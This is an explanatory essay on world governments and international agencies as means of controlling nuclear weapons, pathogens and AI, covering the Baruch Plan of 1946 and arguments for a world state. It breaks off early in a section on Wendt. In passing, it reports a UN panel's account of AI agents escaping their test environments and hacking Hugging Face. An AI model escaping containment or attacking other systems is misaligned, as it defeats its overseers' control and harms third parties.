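# World-level institutions and international agencies as ways to control dangerous technologies

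## What separates a world-level institution from an international agency

World-level institutions and international agencies are two proposed ways of controlling technologies that can do harm across borders, chiefly nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. One government can build such a technology, or let a company build it, and expose people in every other country to the danger. This raises the question of who may forbid that government to go ahead and what power would enforce the prohibition. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, described AI to the UN Security Council as a threat to its members "that none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

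An international agency is a body that sovereign states set up by treaty. It has only the powers they grant it, and they can usually leave. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A world-level institution has authority over every state on at least one matter, and no state can lawfully refuse that authority or withdraw from it. It might govern only a single technology. In its fullest form it would be a world state, holding the only legitimate armed force on Earth, or at least all weapons of war.

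Size has little to do with the difference. An organization with ten thousand inspectors is still an agency if a powerful state may refuse to let them in, and a world-level institution could in principle be quite small.

### Sovereignty and anarchy

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of sovereignty in *Leviathan* (1651). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) condenses it to "supreme legal coercive authority over a particular population and territory". A sovereign can compel anyone inside its borders, and no outsider can lawfully compel it. The United Nations Charter of 1945 rests on this idea. Article 2 affirms the "sovereign equality" of all members and keeps the organisation out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes measures to enforce peace. Limits on a state's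 conduct generally require its consent, which it gives one treaty at a time.

Scholars of international relations call such a system an anarchy. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, define anarchy as the absence of any supreme authority that can use coercion to resolve disputes or enforce law, and note that it does not imply chaos. States in an anarchy can still trade, form alliances, use courts and keep many of their promises.

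Hobbes thought that individuals without a government would live miserably, but he did not conclude that states need a government above them. States protect the work and property of their subjects, so the lack of a world sovereign hurts ordinary people much less than the lack of a national one. Hobbes also thought leagues between states were lawful and profitable "for the time they last". That qualification may not matter much for a trade pact, but it matters a great deal for a ban on a weapon that a state could build in a year or two after quitting the league. Nuclear weapons later persuaded some writers that Hobbes's exception for states no longer held.

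### The collective action problem

Anarchy would be harmless here if every state restrained itself, but the collective action problem is a reason to doubt that they will. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008) describes this problem as a dilemma in which several actors all want to end a common danger, but each would prefer that somebody else do the work.

To see how this goes wrong, suppose states A and B each decide whether to restrain a dangerous technology, say by closing laboratories. A state that does so loses 3 units, but its restraint lowers the danger for both states, which is worth 2 units to each. If both restrain the technology, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A does, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 and B gets 2. The table lists A's result first.

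| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 unit more by not restraining itself, whether B restrains itself (2 instead of 1) or not (0 instead of −1). B faces the same choice, so neither restrains itself and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both did. Promising restraint does not help, because each state would still gain by breaking its promise. An authority could remove that gain by fining every unrestrained state more than 1 unit. With a fine of 2, for example, A does better by restraining itself, whether B does so too (1 instead of 0) or not (−1 instead of −2). Jebari and Adler argue for this kind of remedy when they say that a world system of governance could tax or sanction countries that free-ride and compensate those that pay their share.

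The arithmetic shows that a penalty is needed, but not who would impose it. Other states could impose one through tariffs or embargoes. But punishing is expensive too, and each state would rather leave it to the others, so the original problem recurs among the states that are supposed to punish.

The example also assumes that one state's restraint is worth something even if the other state does not restrain itself, which may be wrong for the worst technologies. Suppose a single reckless laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe, so that restraint is worth 4 units to each state if both practise it and nothing otherwise. Two restrained states still get 1 each. A state that cheats on a restrained partner now gets 0, so it has no reason to cheat. But a state that restrains itself alone loses 3 and gains nothing, so each fears being the only one to do so. Here the states mostly need proof of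 each other's conduct, and an inspector can supply that without any power to punish.

Which version fits bombs, pathogens or AI depends on what a government expects to gain from being the only one to have them. If it expects dominance, the first table applies, and inspection without penalties is not enough. A fair amount of the disagreement between supporters of agencies and supporters of world government is about what governments expect to gain.

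### The monopoly of force

Penalties work inside a country because the state has more force than almost anyone it penalises. The German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a body that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Other people may own guns, but only the state can authorise their use. No one holds that position over states themselves.

Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist, applied Weber's definition of the state to the whole world. He defined a world state as a "global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This monopoly covers the right to use force, and states could keep their weapons. Wendt thought that national armies might survive and that a single UN army was unnecessary, provided some structure could command a collective response to threats. In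 1946, Albert Einstein had proposed a stronger world government, with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". The legal scholar Richard Falk, who opposed world government, defined it more strictly still. He included among its minimum features the complete disarmament of states, compulsory settlement of all disputes, and a global legislature able to enforce its laws.

Wendt's and Einstein's arrangements differ greatly in how they would control dangerous technology. Under Wendt's looser arrangement, a great power would still have the means to defy the central authority, though it would then have to face everyone else's armies, whereas under Einstein's it would have to rearm before it could defy the authority at all.

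### Five forms, from weakest to strongest

An advisory body, such as the UN panel that the General Assembly created in 2025 and Bengio co-chairs, only studies and reports. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the panel's description of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. The panel could make the incident widely known, but it had no power to order OpenAI or the United States to change anything.

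With an inspecting agency, states keep their reactors or laboratories and accept visits under a treaty. If the inspectors find a violation, the states decide among themselves what to do.

With an ownership authority, states give up an activity, and an international body owns and runs it for them. The United States proposed such an authority for atomic energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, which failed. Even though it owns the equipment, the authority is an agency rather than a world-level institution if a state may stay out, or may leave and build its own plant.

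A world federation with limited powers has final authority over specified matters and leaves the rest to states. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a layered scheme in which a world government has "central coercive mechanisms of law enforcement" in some areas and states remain supreme in others. Jebari and Adler summarise a more cautious design by the political theorist Daniel Deudney, in which nobody could use weapons of mass destruction without the agreement of several separate authorities, and no single centre would control them all.

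Beyond the federation lies the world state.

| Form | What it controls | Binds states that never joined? | How it votes | May members leave? | Force it commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Nothing; it publishes findings | No | Usually by consensus of its experts | Yes, or they can ignore it | None |
| Inspecting agency | Access to sites and records | No | Usually a board of member states, by majority | Usually, after notice | None; members decide on any punishment |
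| Ownership authority | The plants, materials or machines themselves | No, unless its founders make it compulsory | A board of states; whether any has a veto is open to dispute | Depends on its treaty | At most, guards at its own sites |
| World federation with limited powers | Listed matters, such as weapons of mass destruction | Yes, on those matters | By majority, with no national veto | No | Enough to enforce its own laws, or a share in the control of certain weapons |
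| World state | Armed force everywhere, plus whatever its constitution adds | Yes | As its constitution provides, with no national veto | No | All legitimate force, or at least all weapons of war |

The institution's powers grow gradually from one form to the next, but the rules on non-members and on leaving change abruptly at the federation. Governments can create any of the weaker forms and still keep the right to refuse.

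The UN Security Council is hard to classify because it looks like a world-level institution for one matter, keeping the peace. Under the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council may cut off a state's trade and communications, and may use armed force if that fails. The UN must also ensure that non-member states respect its principles as far as peace requires. The Charter provides for suspending and expelling members but not for resignation.

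The Security Council differs from a world-level institution mainly because of its voting rule. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Council can therefore bind nearly every state except these five, which matter most here because they all have nuclear weapons and include the two leading AI powers. The Council also has no troops of its own. The Charter provided for members to assign forces to it through special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. Its powers over armaments are weaker still. It is responsible for drawing up plans to regulate them, which it then submits to the members.

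Advocates of gradual integration often point to the European Union as a middle way. Craig notes that its member states kept control of security and defence decisions, so the Union could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war. Britain has since lawfully left the Union.

### The two meanings of "global governance"

Much of the argument over these institutions is about "global governance", a phrase people use to mean quite different things. The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter defines it as "collective organization and regulation without coercion", a looser and less threatening idea than government, and one that networks of national officials could carry out. Craig uses "world government" to cover both loose governance and a full world state. Jebari and Adler's "world system of governance" ranges from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralised world state, and they consider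 these quite similar as ways of reducing the risk of human extinction. That is hard to accept because their system relies partly on sanctions against free riders, and a voluntary union can sanction only the states that choose to remain in it, unless its members are prepared to coerce outsiders.

Diplomats use the phrase just as loosely. In September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The public proposals at the time fell far short of world government. More than twenty leaders had asked for mandatory safety testing, shared reporting of incidents and perhaps a UN-backed institution to oversee the most advanced models, according to Hindustan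 Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An ordinary agency, or something less, could carry out each of these ideas. The United States had meanwhile made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it evidently did not object to all cooperation.

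Part of the disagreement is still about substance. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Kratsios, at an earlier Council meeting, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". That objection would apply equally to a strong agency and a world state.

### The standard objections to world government

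The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups critics of world government by whether they think it infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Those who think it infeasible argue that states value their sovereignty too much ever to accept a higher authority. Jean-Jacques Rousseau raised the related worry that founding such a government might take a revolution more harmful than the wars it would prevent. Those who think it undesirable fear an inescapable tyranny, the loss of distinct cultures, or a government so remote that its laws would lose their effect. Many liberal theorists think it unnecessary because international institutions that limit sovereignty without abolishing it could deal with war, poverty and environmental damage. Defenders of international agencies rely mainly on this last objection, and its strength depends on how effective agencies can be.

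## The 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under one international authority

The United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946, ten months after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Under the plan, an international body would have owned or managed every uranium mine, every enrichment plant and every reactor able to make bomb material, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

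The plan grew out of a declaration of November 1945, in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada accepted that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. The US State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary, to prepare a proposal for the commission, and the committee turned to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, and three industrial executives. Historians usually call their work the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

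### Why its authors gave up on inspection

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the scheme most people had in mind, in which states would renounce atomic weapons and international inspectors would check that they kept their word. The consultants unanimously rejected it, more for political than technical reasons. They called national rivalry in developing atomic energy "the heart of the difficulty". As long as governments competed, each would fear the others, and the consultants thought no inspectorate, however ingenious, could cope with the pressure. The rivalry was dangerous because peaceful and military work share most of their steps. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors in a national plant would see a lawful activity and have to work out what the government meant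 to do with the product.

That would take an enormous staff. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates out U-235, the form of uranium needed for bombs. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably even students, were working. They would need to understand the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Few able scientists would want such a job, and the consultants expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else.

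Even a state that signed in good faith might end up cheating, because suspecting its rivals of secret work would give it a reason to begin its own. Inspection was supposed to make restraint safe by proving that other states were complying, but the consultants thought it could never provide enough proof while governments competed for uranium and ran the plants themselves. They still considered inspection vital to any scheme, and wanted to reduce what inspectors had to look at until the job became practicable.

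### What the Authority would own

Control was easier because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield an explosive, but only with the help of uranium. Rich deposits of both occur only under special geological conditions, so a body that controlled the ores would have leverage over every later stage of production. The consultants conceded that their problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

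They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after subtle alterations. These problems were obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or U-235 of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning them into a weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would therefore have a monopoly on

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
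- enriching uranium;
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives, so that it would know what a violator might try.

States and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, though this was a more marginal case. Such fuel contained an added substance that had to be removed before anyone could use it in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a state diverting the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Since the fuel had to come from the dangerous reactors, they expected the Authority to generate about half of all atomic power itself.

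Denaturing was a weak point. It raised so many public questions that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, convened the project's leading scientists to review how much safety denaturing provided, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The consultants themselves had warned that what counted as safe or dangerous would change, and they wanted the Authority to keep revising the distinction.

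The Authority was to own the plants, rather than just station staff in them, partly because ownership would end the lawful competition for uranium. It would also give scientists constructive work, which would make them easier to recruit, and their research would keep them aware of new ways to cheat. As owner, the Authority could choose mines and design plants to make auditing easier, which inspectors of someone else's plant could not do.

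### An open signal

Ownership also changed what counted as a violation. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, with no need to prove that its purpose was not peaceful, which is hard to do. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light" on which other states could act without waiting to learn where the ore was going. The same applied to building a plutonium reactor or interfering with one of the Authority's. A state might hide a single site, but the consultants thought that getting from mine to bomb required too many large and unusual facilities to hide them all. If the Authority suspected a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the government to let inspectors in.

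The consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants against the host country, since a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. After a seizure, the Authority would have raised the alarm and left the response to governments, whose security would have depended on their ability to arm themselves as fast as the country that had seized the plants.

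Spreading the plants across countries would have created a risk that a government would seize one. Bernard Baruch, the financier who later presented the plan, estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing but only 12 months if it seized a working plant, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. The Authority would thus have made an attempt to build a bomb easier to detect but quicker to complete. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if other states act on the warning within the year, and Baruch doubted that they would under the existing United Nations rules.

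### What Baruch changed

President Truman made Baruch the American representative on the UN Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, set out the American proposal and kept most of the consultants' scheme. It loosened the demand for ownership to "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and let arrangements for mines vary from place to place. Its more important changes concerned what would happen to a violator and when the United States would disarm.

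Baruch began by asking that the treaty fix penalties in advance, as immediate and certain as possible, for five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating material fit for a bomb, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He also suggested that individuals might stand trial, as at Nuremberg. Barnard and colleagues had asked only for warning early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to take appropriate action. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their approach to enforcement as transparency and cooperation in place of immediate punishment.

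Baruch wanted violators to be punished, but a permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to block its own punishment. He told the Commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and proposed removing the veto for atomic violations only.

The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs, saying only that it must do so at some stage. Baruch required the control system to be working and the punishments to be in place before the United States stopped production, disposed of its existing bombs and handed over all its know-how. He did offer to disclose information in stages, starting with the negotiations themselves. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* therefore overstates his terms in saying that he would release no material or information until inspection was complete.

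Some of these terms resemble the advice Baruch received from senior military commanders, whose views he had asked for in writing on 24 May. Admiral William Leahy replied, in a letter among the *Department of State Atomic Energy Files*, that the United States should accept no limit on making bombs until inspection had been "developed, tested, and found effective". He also wanted a majority of the Security Council to be able to impose automatic punishment.

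Craig says the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were stricter still and thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough. His note cites the State Department's published papers for 1946 without a page number, so he is the only source here for the phrase. Leahy's letter and a paper in the Department of State records are better evidence of the general attitude. The paper advised the Joint Chiefs to agree that no realistic inspection system yet in sight would ensure against the production of bombs.

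A 99% chance that no cheating goes undetected might not satisfy a general. Suppose that, compared with a treaty everyone keeps, an open arms race does the United States 1 unit of harm and a secret Soviet monopoly does L units. Signing a treaty with a 1% chance of undetected cheating then has an expected harm of 0.01 × L, which is worse than the arms race whenever L exceeds 100. A government that had just watched two bombs destroy two cities could easily put L higher than that.

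### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946), which reversed the order of steps in Baruch's plan. Every state would renounce atomic weapons at once, destroy its stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The United States was the only state that had any stocks at the time.

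| | Barnard and colleagues, March | Baruch, June | Gromyko, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mines and plants | The Authority owns or leases them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage still to be negotiated | The United States gives them up once controls and punishments are working | The United States destroys them within three months |
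| Response to a violator | Other states act, alone or together | Penalties that the treaty fixes in advance | National courts, with sanctions by the Security Council |
| Veto over punishment | Not discussed | None | Remains |

Each side asked the other to act first. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had a working arsenal. Gromyko's terms would have required the United States to destroy that arsenal before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Each plan left the other side at risk of being the only one to restrain itself, and neither side offered to share that risk, for example by destroying some bombs as each group of mines came under international control.

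In July Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that his government did not favour national enforcement alone and that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated" and said that no inspection could guarantee peace. The American consultants had said nearly the same about inspection without ownership, but their solution was for governments to surrender the plants. Gromyko concluded that the only guarantee was cooperation among nations.

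The Soviet position then softened, at least on paper. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables from Stalin's files. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. At the end of the month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved wording by Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, that called for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. These bodies would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

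### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report to the Security Council that included Baruch's proposals. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled this result home the same evening, and Truman gave the same count in his letter accepting Baruch's resignation.

Later accounts differ on the vote. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, dates it to 31 December, and Craig places it in the Security Council. The confusion probably arose because the Commission's chairman sent its report to the Council with a letter dated 31 December, as the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows. Craig also dates the Acheson–Lilienthal report to January, when work on it had only just begun; it was signed on 16 March.

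Before the vote, Gromyko raised three objections to the report, according to a summary by the Australian delegation to the United Nations. He said that it did not specifically place the control system within the Security Council system, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step.

The Commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, but nine of the ten states had no bomb to give up, and the Commission could only recommend. The plan needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a US government chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a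 bomb.

### What sank the plan

Many writers blame the plan's terms for the Soviet refusal. According to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Molotov said something close to this in October 1946, when he condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. For AI, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

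Gentler terms may not have saved the plan. Baruch's changes explain Gromyko's objection about the veto, but the dispute over who should disarm first was already implicit in the March report. Barnard and colleagues expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years anyway, and they assured their government that if the scheme collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position. The State Department published that assurance, so Moscow could have read it too. Even without Baruch's changes, the Soviet Union would have faced a period in which only the United States had bombs.

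Stalin may also have been unwilling to accept any terms. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Four decades later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. This is a loyal participant's late recollection, published in a book by his son. The Wilson Center cables are consistent with it but do not prove it. They show Stalin and Molotov attending closely to the wording of Soviet proposals, but Holloway warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Craig writes that Stalin would not have agreed "in a million years", which is more emphatic than this evidence allows, although he is probably right about the outcome.

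Others point to timing. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had raised the danger of a postwar arms race with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, before there was a bomb to give up and before Stalin's crash programme. Western leaders never approached Moscow on those lines, so nobody can say whether an early approach would have worked. Boudreaux and colleagues suggest that the 1946 attempt came too early, because the superpowers could agree on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. By then the aim was much smaller, since both kept their arsenals.

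Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The two powers expected different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, around the time Baruch spoke, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. Washington also improvised, often on poor information and for short-term domestic reasons, and secrecy made deliberation worse. This account fits the documents better than any that rests on a single cause. It is weaker on the Soviet side, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written far less about Moscow's decisions than about Washington's.

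Zaidi and Dafoe are equally interested in how so radical a scheme became American policy. The bomb had appeared suddenly, at the end of a catastrophic war, and everyone could see what it did to cities. Scientists had organised themselves to demand international control, and they had enough standing to shape the proposals. Some hard-headed officials also supported it, for their own reasons. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that AI would offer all the same conditions. Private companies develop most of it, it already has uses across the economy, its dangers may not be so vivid in advance, and it has no obvious equivalent of uranium mines, which could be controlled with little disruption to other industries. They also caution that 1946 is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result.

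Craig draws the broadest lesson. He argues that neither government would have disarmed permanently under anything short of an authoritative world government, because any weaker body could miss a hidden bomb. There is strong evidence that the American government would have rejected a weaker body, since Leahy and the Joint Chiefs' advisers demanded more certainty than they thought inspection could provide. But nothing in the documents of 1946 suggests that either government was ready to accept a stronger one. Craig himself says that Stalin worried most about who would run the institution, and that only the United States could have staffed it and supplied the troops to invade a violator. A stronger authority under American control would have alarmed Stalin more.

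## The argument that nuclear weapons require a world state

The failure of the Baruch Plan left atomic weapons in the hands of sovereign states. Some physicists, philosophers and scholars of international relations concluded that no agreement among such states could ever make the weapons safe, and that the world needed to become a single state. Campbell Craig, a professor of international relations at Cardiff University, makes the case most directly today. In steps, the argument goes:

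1. Nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons. States can take every warhead apart, but they will still know how to build new ones.
2. Under anarchy, war between major powers always remains possible, because no authority can prevent it.
3. While such a war is possible, every year carries some chance of nuclear war, and that chance never falls to zero.
4. Over enough years, even a small yearly chance adds up to near certainty.
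5. Only the end of anarchy can therefore remove the danger.
6. Ending anarchy takes a world state that holds all weapons of war.

The political theorist Daniel Deudney accepts everything here except the last step, and he and Craig have argued about it at length.

These writers think disarmament is not enough because states would still know how to build a bomb. In a crisis, any former nuclear power could start rebuilding, and each would fear that another had already started. Craig told E-International Relations that complete and irreversible disarmament "in a world of anarchy cannot work".

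The claim about anarchy is weaker than it looks. Craig supports it with the standard definition of anarchy as a condition in which major war is possible, but that definition doesn't show how likely such a war is. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons and no authority above them, and hardly anyone worries about a war between them. Constructivist scholars, who hold that anarchy is largely what people make of it, think all the nuclear powers could come to regard nuclear war as absurd in the same way. Craig answers that nothing would stop people from changing their minds again. This is true, but the subjects of a world state could also change their minds about obeying it.

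### How a small yearly risk adds up

Let p be the chance that a nuclear war starts in any given year, if none has started before. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Yearly chance | Over 100 years | Over 200 years | Over 1,000 years |
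|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | over 99% |
| 2% | 87% | 98% | over 99% |

Jebari and Adler apply the same formula to a broader danger. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century, from all causes, at one in six, or about 0.18% a year. If the risk per century stayed the same, the cumulative risk would reach 84% over a thousand years.

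Nobody knows the annual probability of nuclear war. Rival powers have had the bomb since the Soviet test of 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the probability were 5% a year, the chance of going that long without one would have been about 2%, so the true figure is probably lower. The chance would have been 46% at 1% a year and 93% at 0.1%, so the record is only slight evidence for 0.1% over 1%.

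Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, thinks the lack of a nuclear war so far makes the danger look smaller than it is. Records opened in recent decades indicate that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people had believed, and historians have documented a series of accidents with the weapons and their control systems. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites more recent evidence from war games that two American institutions ran on a conflict over Taiwan. Three of the fifteen games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. If one took that ratio at face value and gave a Taiwan war a 5% chance each year, the yearly risk of such an exchange from this dispute alone would be 1%. Neither number is very reliable, because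 fifteen games are few, the organisers designed them to study how deterrence fails, and the 5% is only an illustration.

The calculation also assumes that p stays constant, which is its easiest assumption to doubt. Suppose p starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% a year (1%, then 0.98%, then about 0.96%). The chance of nuclear war is then about 35% over the first century and only about 39% over all future time. If p shrinks by 5% a year, the chance over all future time is about 18%. In either case humanity would probably never fight a nuclear war, even if anarchy lasted for ever.

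War can still be certain eventually even if the yearly risk keeps falling, if it falls too slowly. Suppose the chance of war is 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second, and so on. The chance of avoiding war for n years is then 100/101 × 101/102 × 102/103 × ..., where nearly everything cancels to leave 100/(100 + n). That is 50% after a century and 9% after a thousand years, and it keeps falling towards zero even though each year is safer than the last. In general, war is certain eventually only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit.

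The argument therefore works only if anarchy keeps the yearly chance above some floor, or at least stops it from falling quickly. It is not enough for the chance never to reach zero. Craig gives reasons to expect this, chiefly that some leader may panic, some warning system may fail, or some government may refuse to back down. These are good reasons to think the chance is above zero now, but they do not show how far better warning systems, smaller arsenals or friendlier relations could lower it over two centuries.

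A world state would have its own yearly risk, since provinces can rebel and a rebel province could rebuild the bomb. Founding the state might also be dangerous. Craig points out that the nuclear powers' weapons help keep the present order unusually stable, so an attempt to transform that order could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

Suppose an attempt to create a world state carries a single 20% risk of nuclear war, after which the yearly risk is 0.1%. If the yearly risk under anarchy is 1%, the attempt is worth the risk, because it cuts the chance of nuclear war over a century from 63% to about 28%. But if the yearly risk under anarchy is only 0.1%, even a perfectly safe world state would need about 220 years to make up for the danger of creating it. People who disagree about the yearly risk under anarchy will therefore disagree about the world state, even if they accept the rest of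 the reasoning.

### Einstein and Morgenthau

The first advocates thought p was very high. Albert Einstein, University of Chicago president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson all wanted a world state at once. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, they were moved less by idealism than by the belief that nothing else could prevent a third world war fought with atomic bombs. Einstein's demand that the world government alone control offensive weapons follows from this belief, since member states that kept their bombs could still fight that war.

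The idea was briefly respectable. *Reader's Digest* serialised a book by the world-government advocate Emery Reves, and a Senate subcommittee considered motions urging the Truman administration to adopt world federalism as policy. Supporters disagreed about how much the new state should do. Deudney describes a Chicago committee that drafted a constitution for a complete federal democracy, and "minimal" federalists who wanted the state only to have a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

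A few people were willing to use force to create a world government. James Burnham, an American political writer, proposed that the United States use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. According to Craig, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell at one time argued for war on the Soviet Union because he saw no other way to achieve a world government.

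The third world war did not come when these writers expected it. That counts against their sense of urgency, but hardly against their long-run argument, which assumes only that a modest risk of war persists for a long time.

Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist, at first rejected world government. Realists explain international politics by the struggle for power. In 1947 he warned that a world state could become a "totalitarian monster". The hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile changed his mind. By the early 1960s he was writing that the nuclear threat suggested "the abolition of international relations itself", with all nations merging their sovereignty into one state that alone would hold the most destructive weapons.

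Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government". He reasoned that states arm because they compete for power, so they will not disarm until they have settled that competition. Each state would also need to be sure that the others were not hiding weapons, and he thought only a government over all of them could provide that assurance.

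Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but saw no way to reach it, because neither superpower would accept a body stronger than itself. The remaining routes were surrender to the Soviet Union or a war to conquer it, and he rejected both. He therefore recommended diplomacy and modest arms control while the Cold War lasted. He spent much of the 1960s criticising the Vietnam War instead of developing the idea of a world state.

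Craig attributes Morgenthau's pessimism about a world state to the superpowers' rivalry, while Deudney attributes it to his belief that a world state was impossible until people felt a loyalty to the world comparable to nationalism. Deudney calls this position "tragic". The rivalry ended for a time around 1990, when the Soviet Union gave up the contest, which is close to the outcome Morgenthau had said must come first. Washington and Moscow then made deep cuts in their arsenals, but neither offered to hand over the rest to a common authority. Ending the rivalry was evidently not enough, which gives some support to the view that loyalty to the world was the missing condition.

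### Wendt's world state and the desire for recognition

Alexander Wendt tried to show that a world state is coming whether or not anyone plans it. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, gives a state four marks:

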